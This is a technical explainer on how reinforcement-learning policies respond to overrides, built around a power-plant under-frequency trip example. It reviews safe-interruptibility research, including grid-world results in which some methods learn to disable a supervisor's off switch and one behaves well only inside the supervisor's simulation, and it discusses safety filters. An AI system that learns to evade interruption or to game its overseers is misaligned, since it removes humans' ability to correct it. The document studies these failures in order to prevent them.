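Sarsa is related to Q-learning and is named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. It replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update rule with the value of the next action. If the next action is recorded as the one the plant executed, the value after a fall to 57.3 Hz is the value of 0 MW, or −10,000 dollars. Running one generator is then worth −50 dollars, so the policy runs two. In the low-frequency state, Sarsa would still propose 18 MW, because it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current proposal, though this does no harm when the override is a trip.

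Direct reward maximisation uses neither rule. An evolution strategy, for example, runs many slightly different policies for whole episodes, compares their total rewards and moves toward the better ones. On this plant, it would measure an average loss of 50 dollars an hour for policies that run one generator. The total rewards include every effect of the override, but they don't show which action led to which result, so learning is usually much harder.

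| Method, with executed actions stored | Value of the low-frequency state | Value of running one generator | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0 | +50 dollars | One generator |
| Sarsa | −10,000 dollars | −50 dollars | Two generators |
| Direct reward maximisation | Not estimated | −50 dollars | Two generators |

Sarsa can also use the action the policy would have proposed next instead of the one the plant executed. Langlois and Everitt call this version virtual Sarsa and prove that it converges to the same policy as Q-learning.

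### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these methods in two small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues had designed in 2017. In the first, the policy steers a token toward a goal through a square where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the supervisor's off switch, but pressing it requires a detour.

In the other, a bottle of whisky sits on the direct path to the goal. Moving over it earns a small reward, but from then on random moves, mostly away from the goal, replace 90% of the policy's actions. The whisky represents any damage a policy does to its own ability to act.

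| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The main text reports 15 training runs of 100 million steps for each method, although an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million. The results were stable except with virtual Sarsa, where some runs switched between pressing the button and leaving it alone, probably because the step size was fixed.

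No method did well on both tests. The methods that left the off switch alone ignored overrides of every kind, so they also failed to avoid the whisky, which harmed them. The methods that avoided the whisky also disabled the switch. In both tests something replaces the policy's actions, and the stored data does not show whether the cause was a supervisor's decision or self-inflicted damage.

In the example plant, the trip is more like the whisky. A policy that lets the frequency collapse loses control of a generator, which the designer wants it to avoid. An engineer who takes the policy out of service for an hour to test a relay is more like the supervisor. The policy should not learn to make such tests less likely, for instance by keeping the plant too busy for anyone to interrupt the policy.

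The designer can treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to store. If the program stores the proposed action, the override becomes part of how the plant responds. At 57.3 Hz with the timer expired, proposals of 18 MW and 25 MW both lead to an outage. Every estimate for that state falls to −10,000 dollars, including the maximum, so Q-learning now runs two generators. Langlois and Everitt expect the same change to make Q-learning avoid the whisky. Storing the proposed action works only if the override depends solely on the state and the policy's proposal in that state, which is true of a trip but not of a supervisor who judges the policy as a whole.

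They also corrected an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who had suggested that the difference depended on whether a method was on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about a different one. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the override. A designer therefore can't predict the effect of a trip from whether a method is on-policy, and has to check which actions enter the update.

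### Ignoring interruptions on purpose

The idea that a policy should ignore some overrides when it learns comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The shutdowns make outdoor work look less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

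They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}} + \left(1 - \theta\, I(s)\right)\pi$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability that the designer's rule calls for an interruption in state $s$, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy imposed during the interruption, and $\theta$ limits how often interruptions take effect. The underlying policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if it still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task as training continues and $\theta$ rises toward 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learners at once and defines it more simply: the learned policy should have the same expected value whether or not interruptions occurred in training.

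Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. One option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption. The other gives 1 at every step, but after the first step an interruption can force a move that gives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first option is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The second is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. Sarsa learns the interrupted values and chooses the option that gives 0.9, while Q-learning learns to choose the one that gives 1. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use the action the policy would have chosen next, the same change as in virtual Sarsa.

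This is a good aim for tests and manual stops, which are not evidence of whether the policy was running the plant well. It suits the under-frequency trip poorly, because the outage after a trip is a real consequence of low frequency and the relay will still be there when the policy enters service.

The proofs also need something that a relay cannot provide. Training has to try every action in every state again and again, so the interruption must sometimes fail to take effect. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is

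$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}$$

where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, an interruption would still fail to take effect about 7% of the time after a million steps. A simulator can allow that, but a turbine owner would replace a relay that behaved this way.

If the simulated trip acts every time, the training data never include a generator that stays connected after the timer runs out. With executed actions stored, Q-learning's estimate for that case stays at its starting value, or at whatever a neural network extrapolates from other states. A starting value of zero produces a policy that ignores the trip. A starting value below −10,000 dollars produces a policy that avoids the trip, because disconnection looks like the best action at low frequency. The plant's behaviour therefore depends on an initial setting that nobody chose for this purpose. Storing the proposed action removes the problem,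 because the policy can try any proposal and the training data will record that each one ends in an outage.

### Policies that use neural networks

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover methods that keep a table with an entry for each state and action. A policy for a power plant must handle continuous quantities, so designers use neural networks, often trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

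Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on one small problem, where it behaved unlike any of the other methods. The problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that favoured the actions the policy was least likely to propose. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the action worth 1 and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy earned 0.55 by learning to propose mostly the worst action, which made the override choose better ones. REINFORCE split its proposals almost equally between the two better actions and earned −0.54, the lowest result.

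No trip behaves like the override in that test, so the numbers do not apply to the plant. But the test is a reason not to assume that a policy-gradient method will either ignore an override or account for it fully.

When training uses a policy gradient, the program should store the action that the policy proposed, because the gradient is correct when the recorded actions are samples from the policy. The method can then treat the trip as part of the plant. If the program instead records the 0 MW imposed by the relay as the policy's choice, the update raises or lowers the probability of an action that the policy never proposed. This causes a further problem in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO uses the ratio of each recorded action's probabilities under the new and old versions of the policy, and this ratio can become extreme for an action that neither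 version would normally propose.

### A trip that ends the costs

A simulator often ends the episode when the plant trips, so the training program counts no reward or penalty after that point. Training can therefore favor a trip even when the trip itself is penalized.

Suppose running the plant costs 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of running forever is

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = -\frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = -100$$

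If a trip ends the episode with a penalty of 50, tripping at once is worth −50, while operating perfectly and never tripping is worth −100. Tripping after $k$ steps is worth $-100 + 50 \times 0.99^k$, so a trip after one minute scores about −73. Because earlier trips score higher, the policy with the highest score would let the frequency collapse as soon as it could.

The break-even penalty is the running cost divided by $1 - \gamma$, so it depends on the discount factor. A penalty of 200 is enough at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the designer raises $\gamma$ to 0.9999 to make the policy plan further ahead, running forever is worth −10,000, and with the same penalty, tripping again gives a much higher return than running.

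The sign of the reward matters too. If the plant earned 1 per step for supplying power, running forever would be worth +100, and a trip would forfeit the remaining reward. The example plant's reward consists entirely of penalties, so its designer has to deal with this problem.

One repair is to keep counting after the trip and charge for the outage. Suppose each step without power costs 3, because of lost production, and normal running resumes after $n$ steps. The trip is then worth

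$$-3\,\frac{1 - \gamma^n}{1 - \gamma} - \frac{\gamma^n}{1 - \gamma}$$

For a two-hour outage, or 7,200 steps, this sum is almost exactly −300, so the policy does better by keeping the plant running. The simulator can apply the whole penalty when the breaker opens and end the episode there, without simulating the outage.

Discounting still makes the penalties for long outages nearly equal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is −191 for a one-minute outage and −299.5 for a ten-minute outage, but barely larger for a two-hour outage. If the length of an outage depends on the policy's choices, such as how much charge it leaves in the battery for restarting, the designer needs a longer horizon or a separate penalty for those choices.

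The other repair is to make the trip an absorbing state, one the plant never leaves, and to make it worse than any running state. Suppose the largest possible penalty while running is 5 per step. Then running the plant is never worth less than −500. If the absorbing state has a penalty of 6 per step, a trip is worth −600 at the moment it happens, so tripping is always worse than continuing to run. In practice, the program can again apply the −600 as a single penalty at the end of the episode.

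The absorbing state requires only an upper limit on the running cost, whereas the outage charge requires an estimate of what an outage costs. But the absorbing state overstates the harm, so the policy may spend more on fuel than the avoided outages would have cost. The outage charge is the better starting point if the owner knows the cost of lost production.

Even with an accurate outage penalty, tripping can give a higher return than running in some states, such as when running incurs a penalty of 5 per step for hours and an outage only 3. The policy should then have an action for an orderly shutdown, which unloads the generators before their breakers open. Otherwise, it can stop the plant only by letting the frequency fall until the relays act, which shortens the turbines' life.

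### When the best policy avoids every override

For some overrides, even a very small penalty is enough. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, developed a training method in which a backup policy takes over whenever a proposed action is too risky. Let $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ be an estimate of the risk of failure after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the backup policy $\mu$. The override acts when

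$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

that is, when the proposal is riskier than the backup's own action by more than a margin $\eta$. The difference is called an advantage, which gives the method its name.

The backup then steers the real system to safety, but the training data instead record the proposed action, a negative reward and a move to an absorbing state where every later reward is zero. Each running step has a reward between 0 and 1, so the absorbing state is never better than continuing. An ordinary learning algorithm can train on these data without special treatment of constraints.

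Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for this modified problem never triggers the override, provided that the penalty is negative and every state in which the override can act offers at least one action that doesn't trigger it. Any policy that sometimes triggers the override can be improved by changing it only in the states where it does so, so that it picks a permitted action instead. The changed policy avoids the penalty and continues to collect rewards that are never negative, so it scores higher.

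The size of the penalty doesn't matter in this argument, because the policy can always avoid the penalty at the last moment without giving up any earlier reward. The advantage rule guarantees that the policy has the choice it needs to do this, since the rule always allows the action with the lowest estimated risk.

With an under-frequency trip, the policy may have no such choice. When the example plant has an inertia constant of 1 second and the battery fails, no set-point can stop the frequency from reaching 57.5 Hz. By the time the relay acts, the breaker opens whatever the policy proposes. The theorem then doesn't establish whether the best policy avoids the trip, and Wagener and colleagues give a small example in which it doesn't. A policy receives a reward of 1 for moving to a state from which the override is certain, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, taking the reward and accepting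 the override is better unless the penalty for the override is greater than about 1.01. If the override comes 600 steps after the reward, the penalty must be greater than about 416.

The trip's designer can still use the result by adding a rule that acts before the trip. On the example plant, such a rule could refuse any command to shut down a generator if that would leave less than 200 megajoules of stored energy. The policy can always avoid this override by leaving the generator on, so any negative penalty is enough in theory. Safety filters also act at this earlier stage and have their own optimality theorem.

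The argument applies to the plant only after a change to its reward. The reward is negative at every running step, so a policy would gain by entering an absorbing state with zero reward. Adding a constant to the reward at every running step, large enough that it is never negative, removes this incentive and rewards continued operation. The constant doesn't change the ranking of policies that never trigger the override.

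The method restricts what the policy can learn. If the best unrestricted policy would often trigger the override, training can't find it. Wagener and colleagues bound the loss of total reward by

$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the discounted probability that the policy used for comparison would trigger the override, and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall left by imperfect training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, total reward can't exceed 100. If $P$ is 1%, the override costs at most 2. If $P$ is 50% or more, the bound is 100 or more and guarantees nothing.

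The method was tested with PPO on two simulated robots. One, the half-cheetah, is a two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed and fails if one part of its body leaves a permitted range of heights. The method reduced safety violations during training by orders of magnitude compared with standard constrained training methods.

Whether the policy was safe without the override depended heavily on the choice of override during training. A simple rule predicted the height one step ahead and ended the episode if the prediction was out of range. Training with this rule produced no violations, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. A rule that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that remained safe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule often acted when it was already too late for any action to keep the height in range. An under-frequency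 trip also acts late, so a clean record with the trip in place does not show that the policy is safe without it.

### Choices for the trainer

The training program should store both the proposed and the executed action, and label the cause of any difference. It can then train on the proposed action for trips, so that the policy learns the consequences of low frequency. If an engineer takes control for a test, a method such as Q-learning can use the executed actions, so that the policy learns about the plant from the interruption without learning to avoid engineers. A policy-gradient method can't use executed actions in this way, so the simplest option is to end the episode when the test begins and estimate the value of the remaining time as if the policy had stayed in control.

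Deleting every interrupted episode would be a mistake. On the quiet night, it would remove the one hour in 100 that ended in a trip and keep the 99 in which one generator saved 50 dollars, so the data would show a saving with no risk. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

Training should normally include a simulated trip, with its delay, its latch and the time needed to restart. A simulator without one lets generators run at 57.3 Hz indefinitely, so the policy will learn to rely on operation that the real relay would stop. Simulating the trip also gives the policy practice in running the site with one machine missing. The simulated relay must have the same settings as the real one, so changing the threshold is a reason to retrain and retest the policy.

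The policy should be penalized for tripping, to discourage outages and keep demands on the trip rare. In the earlier calculation, ten demands a year raised the estimated accident rate nearly twentyfold. Because the relay protects the turbine, the designer can base the penalty on the real cost of an outage instead of raising it until it seems safe. When Wagener and colleagues varied the penalty on the half-cheetah, larger penalties made the trained policy safer when run without the override but reduced its reward. The plant's reward should also keep its small penalty for low stored energy.

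It is harder to decide whether the policy should learn directly from trips in service. Real trips contain information that no simulator has, including evidence of faults that nobody thought to model. But if the plant trips once in ten years, an automatic update would be based on a single example and would change the policy before anyone understood the event. The new policy would also have no operating record to support the assumed demand rate. A safer procedure is to freeze the policy in service, find out why the trip occurred, add the event to the simulator and retrain offline. Engineers can then compare the old and new policies on the same event before they approve the change.

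### Running the policy without the trip

Engineers can check whether a policy relies on the trip by running it in a simulator with the trip removed. They should never do this on the real plant, where removing the trip would bypass its protection. The test repeats the same equipment failures and load changes with and without the simulated relay. Each pair of runs is identical until the relay first opens a breaker and can differ only after that, so the frequency reaches the trip's threshold and stays there in the same number of runs with the relay as without it.

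Suppose two policies each cause two trips in 10,000 simulated hours, so they look equally good with the relay in place. Without the relay, one policy brings the frequency back above 57.5 Hz within three seconds each time, which uses about 6% of the 50 seconds that General Electric's 1974 curve allows a turbine at that frequency. The other leaves the frequency there for a minute, which exceeds the allowance in a single event. The second policy depends on the relay to save the turbine. If the real trip fails on one demand in 230, the turbine would survive that failure under the first policy but not the second.

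A policy trained with a perfect simulated trip may do badly in this test simply because its training never included running a connected generator at such low frequencies. The designer can add this experience by making the simulated trip fail in a small share of training episodes. The reward must then include a penalty for the turbine life used at low frequency. Without it, a failed trip would increase the reward, since it avoids an outage and incurs almost no penalty.

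The simulator also has to be realistic below 57.5 Hz, where pumps slow down and boilers lose output. A simulator that leaves out these effects will make recovery look easier than it is.

The test scenarios should stay out of training. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, direct reward maximisation produced a policy that behaved well in a supervisor's simulation but outside it exploited a flaw in the reward. Engineers who retrain a policy until it passes the test are also selecting for success in it, so they need a new set of failure scenarios for each version.

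## Adding a safety filter ahead of the trip

If a policy relies on the relay to protect the turbine, the site blacks out every time the relay trips, which costs far more than running a second generator. Designers therefore add a safety filter, which some papers call a shield, to correct unsafe actions before the trip is needed. The earlier rule against leaving less than 200 megajoules of stored energy is a simple example.

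### The parts of a filter

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a filter into a monitor, which calculates a safety margin, a fallback policy, which supplies a safe action, and an intervention rule, which determines what the plant executes. In most filters, the rule is a switch:

$$
\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(s,a) > \Delta_{\min} \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
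$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $\Delta(s,a)$ its safety margin in state $s$, $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest margin the designer accepts, and $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ the fallback policy.

On a quiet night with a load of 40 MW, the example plant's policy might propose to shut down the second of two generators, run the other at 20 MW and take 20 MW from the battery. The monitor then calculates what would happen if the battery failed. With a battery output of $P$ megawatts and $E$ megajoules stored in the rotors, the frequency would fall at $60P/2E$ hertz per second. The load-shedding breaker opens 0.28 seconds after the frequency crosses 59.0 Hz, so if shedding then restores the balance, the lowest frequency is

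$$
f_{\min} = 59.0 - 0.28 \times \frac{60P}{2E}
$$

With one generator, $E$ is 100 megajoules and the lowest frequency is 57.3 Hz, which is below the trip threshold. A filter that requires at least 57.8 Hz would reject the proposal. It could then keep the second generator on, with each generator supplying 10 MW and the battery still supplying 20 MW, which raises the lowest frequency to about 58.2 Hz. This is a much smaller correction than starting every generator and idling the battery. Cutting the battery to 14 MW with one generator running would also satisfy the formula, but that generator would have to supply 26 MW, more than its rating.

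The filter has to make this correction before anything fails, because afterwards it would be as late as the policy.

### Barrier functions, prediction and reachability

A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside a region the designer knows to be safe and zero at its edge. The filter limits how quickly $h$ may shrink:

$$
\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h
$$

To keep the frequency above 59.2 Hz, the designer could use $h = f - 59.2$ with $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second. The frequency may then fall by at most 0.3 Hz per second at 59.8 Hz, by 0.1 Hz per second at 59.4 Hz, and not at all at 59.2 Hz. With all four generators running, each megawatt of shortage lowers the frequency by 0.075 Hz per second, so at 59.8 Hz the filter permits a shortage of at most 4 MW. If the policy's set-points would leave the plant 6 MW short, the filter adds 2 MW from the battery.

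That works only if the battery has 2 MW to spare. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that barrier functions don't guarantee that the required action stays within the equipment's limits. This $h$ also doesn't account for stored energy. At 60 Hz it has the same value with one generator running as with four, so the filter would have accepted the dangerous proposal on the quiet night.

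A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. It accepts the proposal if the simulated plant breaks no limit and reaches a known safe state within a set time, called the horizon. In the earlier example, the policy shuts down a generator at 5:50 and the day shift's motors start at 6:00, before the generator can restart. A filter that only looked for violations in the next five minutes would allow the shutdown. Requiring a safe end state, such as two generators running, prevents this mistake. But with a five-minute horizon, the filter would also reject harmless shutdowns at midnight, because no restart fits into five minutes. A longer horizon makes the filter more permissive, but it requires more computing and depends more on forecasts.

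Reachability analysis works backwards from failure to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. For a simple case, suppose the four governors together can raise generation by 2 MW per second, and failure means reaching 59.0 Hz, where load shedding starts. A shortage of $D$ megawatts then lasts $D/2$ seconds and lowers the frequency by $0.075D^2/4$. The plant is in the safe set if

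$$
f - 0.019D^2 > 59.0
$$

Starting from 60 Hz, the plant can survive a shortage of about 7.3 MW. From 59.5 Hz it can survive only 5.2 MW, so a 6 MW shortage at that frequency puts it outside the safe set even though the frequency is still half a hertz above the limit. With one generator running, the plant has a quarter of the stored energy and its governor responds a quarter as fast, so it can survive a shortage of only 1.8 MW from 60 Hz.

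A filter built on this set interferes as little as possible because it rejects only actions that would take the plant outside the set. But calculating the set becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows, and a real plant has far more than two.

### Training inside a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance compared with the best policy that never fails, although many researchers expect a filter to limit how well a policy can perform.

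Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that are certain to keep the next state inside the largest safe set. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces any action outside $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ with one from it. The filter is also called least-restrictive because it leaves every action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ unchanged.

The theorem shows that training behind a perfect filter never takes the plant out of the safe set, whatever actions the learning algorithm outputs. It also shows that an algorithm known to converge on ordinary problems converges on the filtered one. Finally, if the trained policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on the filtered problem, running that policy through the same filter achieves a value within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

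The main step in the proof compares two versions of the Bellman equation. In the filtered problem the policy can propose anything, while in the original problem it can choose only safe actions:

$$
\sup_{a \in A}\left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]\right\} = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]\right\}
$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and "sup" is essentially the maximum. The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and can output any safe action. Both problems therefore have the same best value in every state. The policy needs no information about the filter and no penalty for triggering it.

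The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training run starts inside the safe set. It also assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time. The learning algorithm's own requirements, such as enough exploration, must still hold with the filter in place.

On the example plant, running one generator and accepting a very rare outage might earn more in total than always running two. A filter that forbids this would then lose the difference, but the theorem leaves out this loss because it compares only with policies that never fail. Wagener and colleagues' bound includes the loss relative to policies that would trigger the override.

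Requiring the filter to guarantee safety with certainty may also leave the safe set empty, because equipment can fail at random. To avoid this, the designer must list the failures the filter should cover. The theorem then applies only to an idealised plant that has no other failures.

### Why a trip is not a perfect filter

Whether the trip keeps the plant safe depends on what counts as failure. If a blackout counts, the trip is not a perfect filter, because it stops the plant instead of keeping it running inside the safe set.

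If safety means only avoiding turbine damage, a disconnected turbine is safe, but the trip is more restrictive than necessary. Suppose the frequency is 57.3 Hz, the timer has run out, and the policy's proposed action would bring the frequency back above 57.5 Hz within three seconds. An undamaged turbine could tolerate the low frequency for that long, but the relay opens the breaker regardless of the proposal.

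So the theorem guarantees nothing about a policy trained with the trip as its only override. That policy may earn less reward than the best safe policy, and each trip disconnects a generator the grid needs.

### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In the first, a small car drove to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the second, it drove around a circle as fast as it could inside a square wall. They ran each method with five random seeds and compared them after 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

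Exact reachability analysis is practical for at most about six continuous quantities, and the car's sensors supplied at least 40. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimated whether a state was safe. Their value-based filter used the network's estimate directly. Their rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came almost to a stop.

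With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its network made errors, but fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Both filtered policies finished with scores at least as high as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time exploring actions that would have hit the wall.

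The figure of zero covers only the training of the driving policy, not the two million simulated steps that trained the fallback. A designer who followed the same method would still need a simulator in which failures do no harm.

The rollout-based filter could also always aim for a simple safe state, because a stationary car cannot hit a wall. A power plant has no such simple option, since stopping the generators would cause the blackout that the filter is there to prevent. On the example plant, the safe state would have to be a running one, perhaps with at least two generators on, spare capacity on each and little power coming from the battery.

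### Chattering and dependence

A policy and a filter designed separately can work against each other. For example, the policy might cut generation to save fuel until the frequency nears the filter's limit, at which point the filter adds battery power. When the frequency recovers slightly, the filter withdraws its correction and the policy cuts generation again. The battery's output then jumps up and down every few seconds. This switching, which engineers call chattering, wastes energy and adds wear.

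Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried to reduce chattering by including the filter in training. In simulation, a small quadrotor had to fly a figure eight slightly larger than its position limits allowed, so the filter constantly had to correct it. The filter predicted 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. During training, the researchers filtered every action, started each run from a state the filter could certify as safe, and penalized each correction in proportion to the square of its size.

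The table shows average scores out of 250. The last column measures how abruptly the commands changed when the filter was on, so a lower number means less chattering.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| Unfiltered, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
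| Filtered, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

The best filtered policy scored only four points more than the best unfiltered one, and each result had a standard deviation of about 14. The filter improved safety during training far more, cutting the share of training steps that broke a limit from 83% with no filter or penalty to about 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter.

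With a correction penalty of 1, the policy scored 214 with the filter but 31 without it, because it had learned to rely on the filter to keep the drone safe. Raising the penalty to 10 restored the average score without the filter with almost no tradeoff, but the drone still broke its limits.

The researchers also flew a real drone five times with each of several policies. The policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 264 out of a possible 375, and the one trained with a filter and a penalty of 1 scored 316. A policy trained with a penalty for violations but no filter scored 312, so most of the gain did not require a filter in training.

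If the filter fails, for example because its computer stops, a policy that has come to depend on it could soon take the frequency to the trip threshold. The power plant should therefore switch at once from the policy to the conventional controller.

### Blending instead of switching

On-off filters can also slow learning. If the fallback sets the battery to 10 MW whenever the filter rejects a proposal, rejected proposals of 15 MW and 20 MW both produce 10 MW and the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't indicate to the learning algorithm that 15 MW was closer to acceptable.

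Cao and colleagues replaced the switch with a gradual blend of the policy's action $a$ and the fallback's action $a^{\text{safe}}$:

$$
\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a^{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}
$$

The margin $m$ is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary, where the fallback takes over completely. Training also adjusts $p$, which determines how close to the boundary the fallback starts to matter. Halfway to the boundary, the fallback has a weight of 38% if $p$ = 1 and 18% if $p$ = 3. If the policy proposes 20 MW and the fallback 10 MW, the battery would deliver 16.2 MW with $p$ = 1 and 18.2 MW with $p$ = 3. The blend also reduces the random variation in the policy's actions near the boundary, where exploration is most dangerous.

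The table compares blending with an on-off filter on four simulated tasks, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | On-off score | On-off violations | Blended score | Blended violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 385 | 0 | 478 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124 | 0 | −131 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 18 | 50 | 741 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,881 | 0.2 | 2,015 | 0 |

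Blending helped greatly on the quadrotor but slightly reduced the score on the glucose task. On the four-legged robot, the difference was small compared with the variation between seeds. In a separate cart-pole test, the fallback pulled the cart toward the centre of the track, while the task required it to stand 10 or 20 centimetres away from the centre. With the on-off filter, interventions stopped becoming rarer after about 20,000 steps and learning stalled. Blending avoided this, and it also worked in three training runs on a real cart and pole.

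These results don't contradict the theorem. The on-off filter in this comparison used a simple elliptical safe region, which is generally smaller than the largest safe set, so the filter was not least-restrictive. The theorem also describes what an algorithm eventually reaches if it converges, and neural networks often have no convergence guarantee.

Blending suits the example plant's battery, whose output can take any value within its range, but it doesn't suit the decision to shut down a generator, because a breaker is either open or closed. Blending also needs a fallback that already works. Cao and colleagues derived theirs from a model of each system.

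### Filters on simulated power networks

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for the example plant. The test simulated an isolated village network with two fuel generators, a wind turbine and a battery, using a year of measured load and wind data. Once a minute, the policy could start or stop a generator and set the battery's power. Its reward penalised fuel use and battery wear.

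Each device had its own small filter. For example, one filter kept the battery's charge within limits, and each generator's filter enforced a three-minute warm-up and a minimum running time of 30 minutes. A top-level filter matched generation to load. This structure lets an engineer check one simple rule at a time.

The hardest rule for the filter to enforce concerned future shortfalls in generation. A generator that has just started to cool down can be unavailable for up to eight minutes, during which the load may rise. Before accepting an action, the top filter simulated the next nine minutes, with a fallback that tried to start generators at every step. In the worst-case simulation, the load rose and the wind fell as fast as they ever had in the historical data, while the battery discharged at full power. If generation would fall short, the filter chose the closest action from which the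 plant could still recover.

In tests covering 100 days, the filtered policy burned 24% less fuel than a rule already in industrial use, caused similar battery wear and broke no constraints. A policy trained with Lagrange multipliers also avoided power shortages, but it used more fuel. The filter could not compensate for a bad policy, since random actions passed through the same filter performed poorly.

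In contrast to the drone results, a penalty for triggering the filter made this policy worse, because the policy kept generators running longer to avoid the penalty. The two studies penalised different things in systems with very different dynamics, so neither result shows whether a penalty would help in another plant. A designer can start without a penalty, since the theorem does not require one, and add a small one if the policy chatters or triggers the filter too often.

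Nekoei and colleagues' guarantee depends on an accurate digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant and updates from its sensors. In the tests, the twin always had the devices' exact state. The study tracked power balance, not frequency, once a minute, and its worst case did not include a sudden generator failure. The example plant would need such a filter to plan its reserves. It would also need a separate calculation, like the one for the battery failure, to cover the first second after a fault.

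*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) did include frequency. It simulated the main transmission grid of north-eastern North America, with 48 generators. A decision transformer, trained on 12 simulated hours of conventional control, adjusted the generators' set-points every 0.1 seconds. This type of model predicts actions from a recent sequence of states and actions, much as a language model predicts words.

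Each proposal went through two checks. The first estimated the flow on every transmission line and rejected the proposal if any line would be overloaded. The second used the swing equation to simulate the next second, and rejected the proposal if the frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. After a rejection, conventional control set the generators' output. The whole sequence took about 10 milliseconds.

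At the reduced inertia used for the main tests, about 3.1 seconds, the filter rejected 0.78% of proposals. At the network's original inertia of 5.2 seconds, it rejected 99.9%, even though more inertia should make frequency easier to control. The conventional controller was therefore running the network almost alone. Shamseldein attributes the rejections to training on the low-inertia network, but the study also describes training data with inertia from 3 to 8 seconds, so this explanation is incomplete.

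The study provides little evidence that the filter prevents low frequency. Its simulator forced generation to match load at every step, and the lowest frequency was about 59.4 Hz with either controller. The swing-equation model also treats all 48 generators as one machine, so it cannot represent groups of generators swinging against each other. The published procedure applies the conventional controller's action without checking it, which is reasonable only if that controller is safe in every state where it might take over.

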